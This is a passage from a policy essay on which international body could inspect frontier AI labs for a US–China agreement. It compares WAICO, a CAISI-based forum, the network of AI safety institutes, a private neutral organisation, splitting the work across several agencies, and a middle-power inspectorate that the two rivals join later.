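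None of this work involves visiting data centres, so WAICO would need an agreement that gave it access and staff who could make use of it. Winning the US government's trust would be much harder. The same institute presents WAICO as central to a Chinese-led alternative to American export controls, so an American president who let it into a frontier lab would face an uproar at home. WAICO's headquarters in China would raise further doubts about any finding that cleared a Chinese lab. WAICO is better suited to sharing benefits, since its members may prefer to get training and computing power from a source that the United States can't cut off. The institute lists models that could help to make biological weapons among the subjects on which the United States and China could still work together.

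On 13 May 2026, hours before Trump met Xi in Beijing, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the United States could use its lead in AI to build a global organisation with China as a member. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reports that he compared it to the IAEA. He said one way to create it would be to connect the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, with safety institutes in other countries. This was only a sketch, given in answer to a question at a press briefing.

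China was no longer part of the idea when OpenAI put it in writing. In a Financial Times article at the start of July, Altman proposed a US-led forum that would offer "expert and impartial analysis" and share technology with countries and companies that follow its rules (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, quotes that proposal and wants a global approach "built on democratic values", but doesn't mention China. OpenAI repeated its call for American leadership in September, and *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* (2026) asked whether Beijing would be happy to let the United States define the standards.

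Chinese officials probably wouldn't accept a body built around CAISI as an impartial judge of Chinese compliance, however fair its scientists were, because it would begin inside the department that tightened China's access to chips in November. The United States proposed the IAEA and has always had great influence there, but the Soviet Union was also a founding member, and both had seats on the Board from the start. OpenAI is also one of the companies that the body built around CAISI would inspect. Lehane's version is still more useful than Altman's, because he wanted to include China and pointed to the people who already know how to test frontier models.

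### What the safety institutes could lend

AI safety institutes are government offices that study and test advanced models. Ten governments helped set up an international network of these institutes: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network grew out of a summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to the UK government, its members were to share information about what models can do and how they fail, and to monitor incidents.

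The network has no inspectors of its own. Its members test models that companies hand over, mostly under voluntary agreements. They could run a joint test for a new agreement within months, faster than any other candidate could. To inspect anything more, they would need laws that require labs to give them access, and an agreement that lets one country's experts into another's data centres. China is outside the network, and each institute answers to a government, so China would see the network as an American alliance.

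A host could use the institutes' published tests and hire some of their staff, rather than borrow experts as UNSCOM did. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has offered the expertise of the country's institute, the best known of the group, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Finland and Estonia want Europe to be able to evaluate the most advanced models independently, according to caleaeuropeana.ro's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*. If other countries developed the same skills, a host could choose from many more experts who had never worked for either rival.

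### A private organisation in a neutral country

A private body can start work as soon as it has funding, but it needs the owner's permission to enter a site unless a treaty gives it a right of access. The International Committee of the Red Cross has such a right. It is a private association under Swiss law, governed by Swiss citizens, but the Geneva Conventions entitle its delegates to visit prisoners of war on both sides. An AI agreement could similarly name a private scientific body as its inspector, and states would not need to found an international organisation.

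The Red Cross precedent has two limits. Delegates who visit prisoners normally report in confidence to the detaining government, which is one reason governments let them in. An AI inspectorate that reported only to the inspected party would not reassure anyone else. The Red Cross also depends on voluntary contributions, mostly from governments, and it had to cut well over a thousand jobs after a funding shortfall in 2023. A private AI host would need guaranteed funding from both rivals, or it would end up relying on rich donors, many of whom made their fortunes in technology.

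Neutral countries can still be drawn into disputes with great powers. Switzerland adopted the European Union's sanctions against Russia in 2022, and Russia then stopped treating it as neutral. In August 2025 the United States imposed a 39% tariff on Swiss goods, which it later reduced. The tariff was unrelated to AI, but it shows how much economic pressure a great power can put on the country where a host is based.

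Singapore trades heavily with both the United States and China and has an AI safety institute. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, supported the Call because AI's risks cross borders, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. But Singapore has also joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains, as UA.News' *US and nine countries sign AI supply chain security declaration* reports. Chinese officials could fairly question Singapore's neutrality because of this.

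Where the organisation stores its evidence matters more than where it has its offices. It could keep its headquarters in Geneva and its archive in two countries, so that no single country could seize or shut down everything. The seat agreement should also guarantee visas for staff of every nationality.

### One agency or several

The signatories of the Call imagine one institution. In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace thought a single body unlikely. They predicted a "regime complex", a loose set of overlapping institutions with different members and tasks. Events have supported them so far, as the UN panel, WAICO, the institutes' network and the Paris Call now coexist with nobody in charge of them all.

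Whether several bodies are also safer than one depends on how they divide the work. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a government blocks or captures any one body. If three bodies each do the whole job, the chance that all three fail is only 0.8%. But if one keeps the register, another inspects and a third judges, the agreement needs all of them, and the chance that at least one fails is 49%. These figures assume that the failures are unrelated, but the same government could block all three.

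It therefore makes sense for more than one organisation to carry out inspections, as in Argentina and Brazil, which admit inspectors from both their joint agency and the IAEA. But the chip register should be kept in one place, so that a registrar can compare the sender's and recipient's records of every shipment.

Having several bodies can also lead them to compete for members by being lenient. If WAICO certified Chinese labs and a US-led forum certified American ones, each side could get a clean report from a body friendly to it. Linked bodies would need shared rules and standards of evidence, and writing those is much of the work of founding a single agency.

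### Could middle powers go first?

The countries behind the Call could found an inspectorate themselves and let the two rivals join later. They could afford it, since the OPCW runs on less than €100 million a year, and a similar budget split among 20 countries would average less than €5 million each. They would also have something to inspect, because American companies use data centres in some of the countries that signed the Call. The founders could pass laws giving inspectors access to every large data centre on their own territory, whoever owns the chips. After a few years the body would have trained staff, tested seals and a record of findings that sceptics in Washington and Beijing could examine.

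Great powers sometimes join late, and some never join. China joined the IAEA in 1984, 27 years after it was founded, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992. Delays that long are discouraging for an AI agreement. The International Criminal Court opened in 2002 without the United States, China or Russia, and in 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on several of its judges. Unlike the IAEA, the court claims authority over crimes that Americans commit on its members' territory. An AI inspectorate that visited American-owned data centres abroad might provoke a similar reaction, and the companies might build elsewhere.

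The founders' ties to the United States are another problem. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have signed both the Call and the Pax Silica declaration, and UA.News cites a report that Germany, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the declaration too. China could therefore see an inspectorate run by these countries as an American project, even if the United States had not joined. The founders could reduce that suspicion by recruiting members of WAICO and choosing a first head whom China could accept. They could also reserve two board seats for the rivals and let both renegotiate the access rules when they joined. However, founders eager to attract the rivals might write rules too weak to catch violations.

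Some critics think the approach is a distraction. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, says in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on regardless. He wants the European Union and the United States to enforce their existing laws, with heavy fines and prison sentences for executives. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, similarly wants every country to license AI companies and make them liable for harm. They are right that negotiations can become an excuse for doing nothing. But a middle-power inspectorate would itself need national laws to gain entry, and those laws don't give one rival a way to find out what the other is doing.

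Middle powers could build the register, the staff and the equipment, but they can't slow the race between the United States and China by themselves. Their work would be most valuable after an incident that changed minds in both governments, because neither would then want to wait three and a half years for inspectors.
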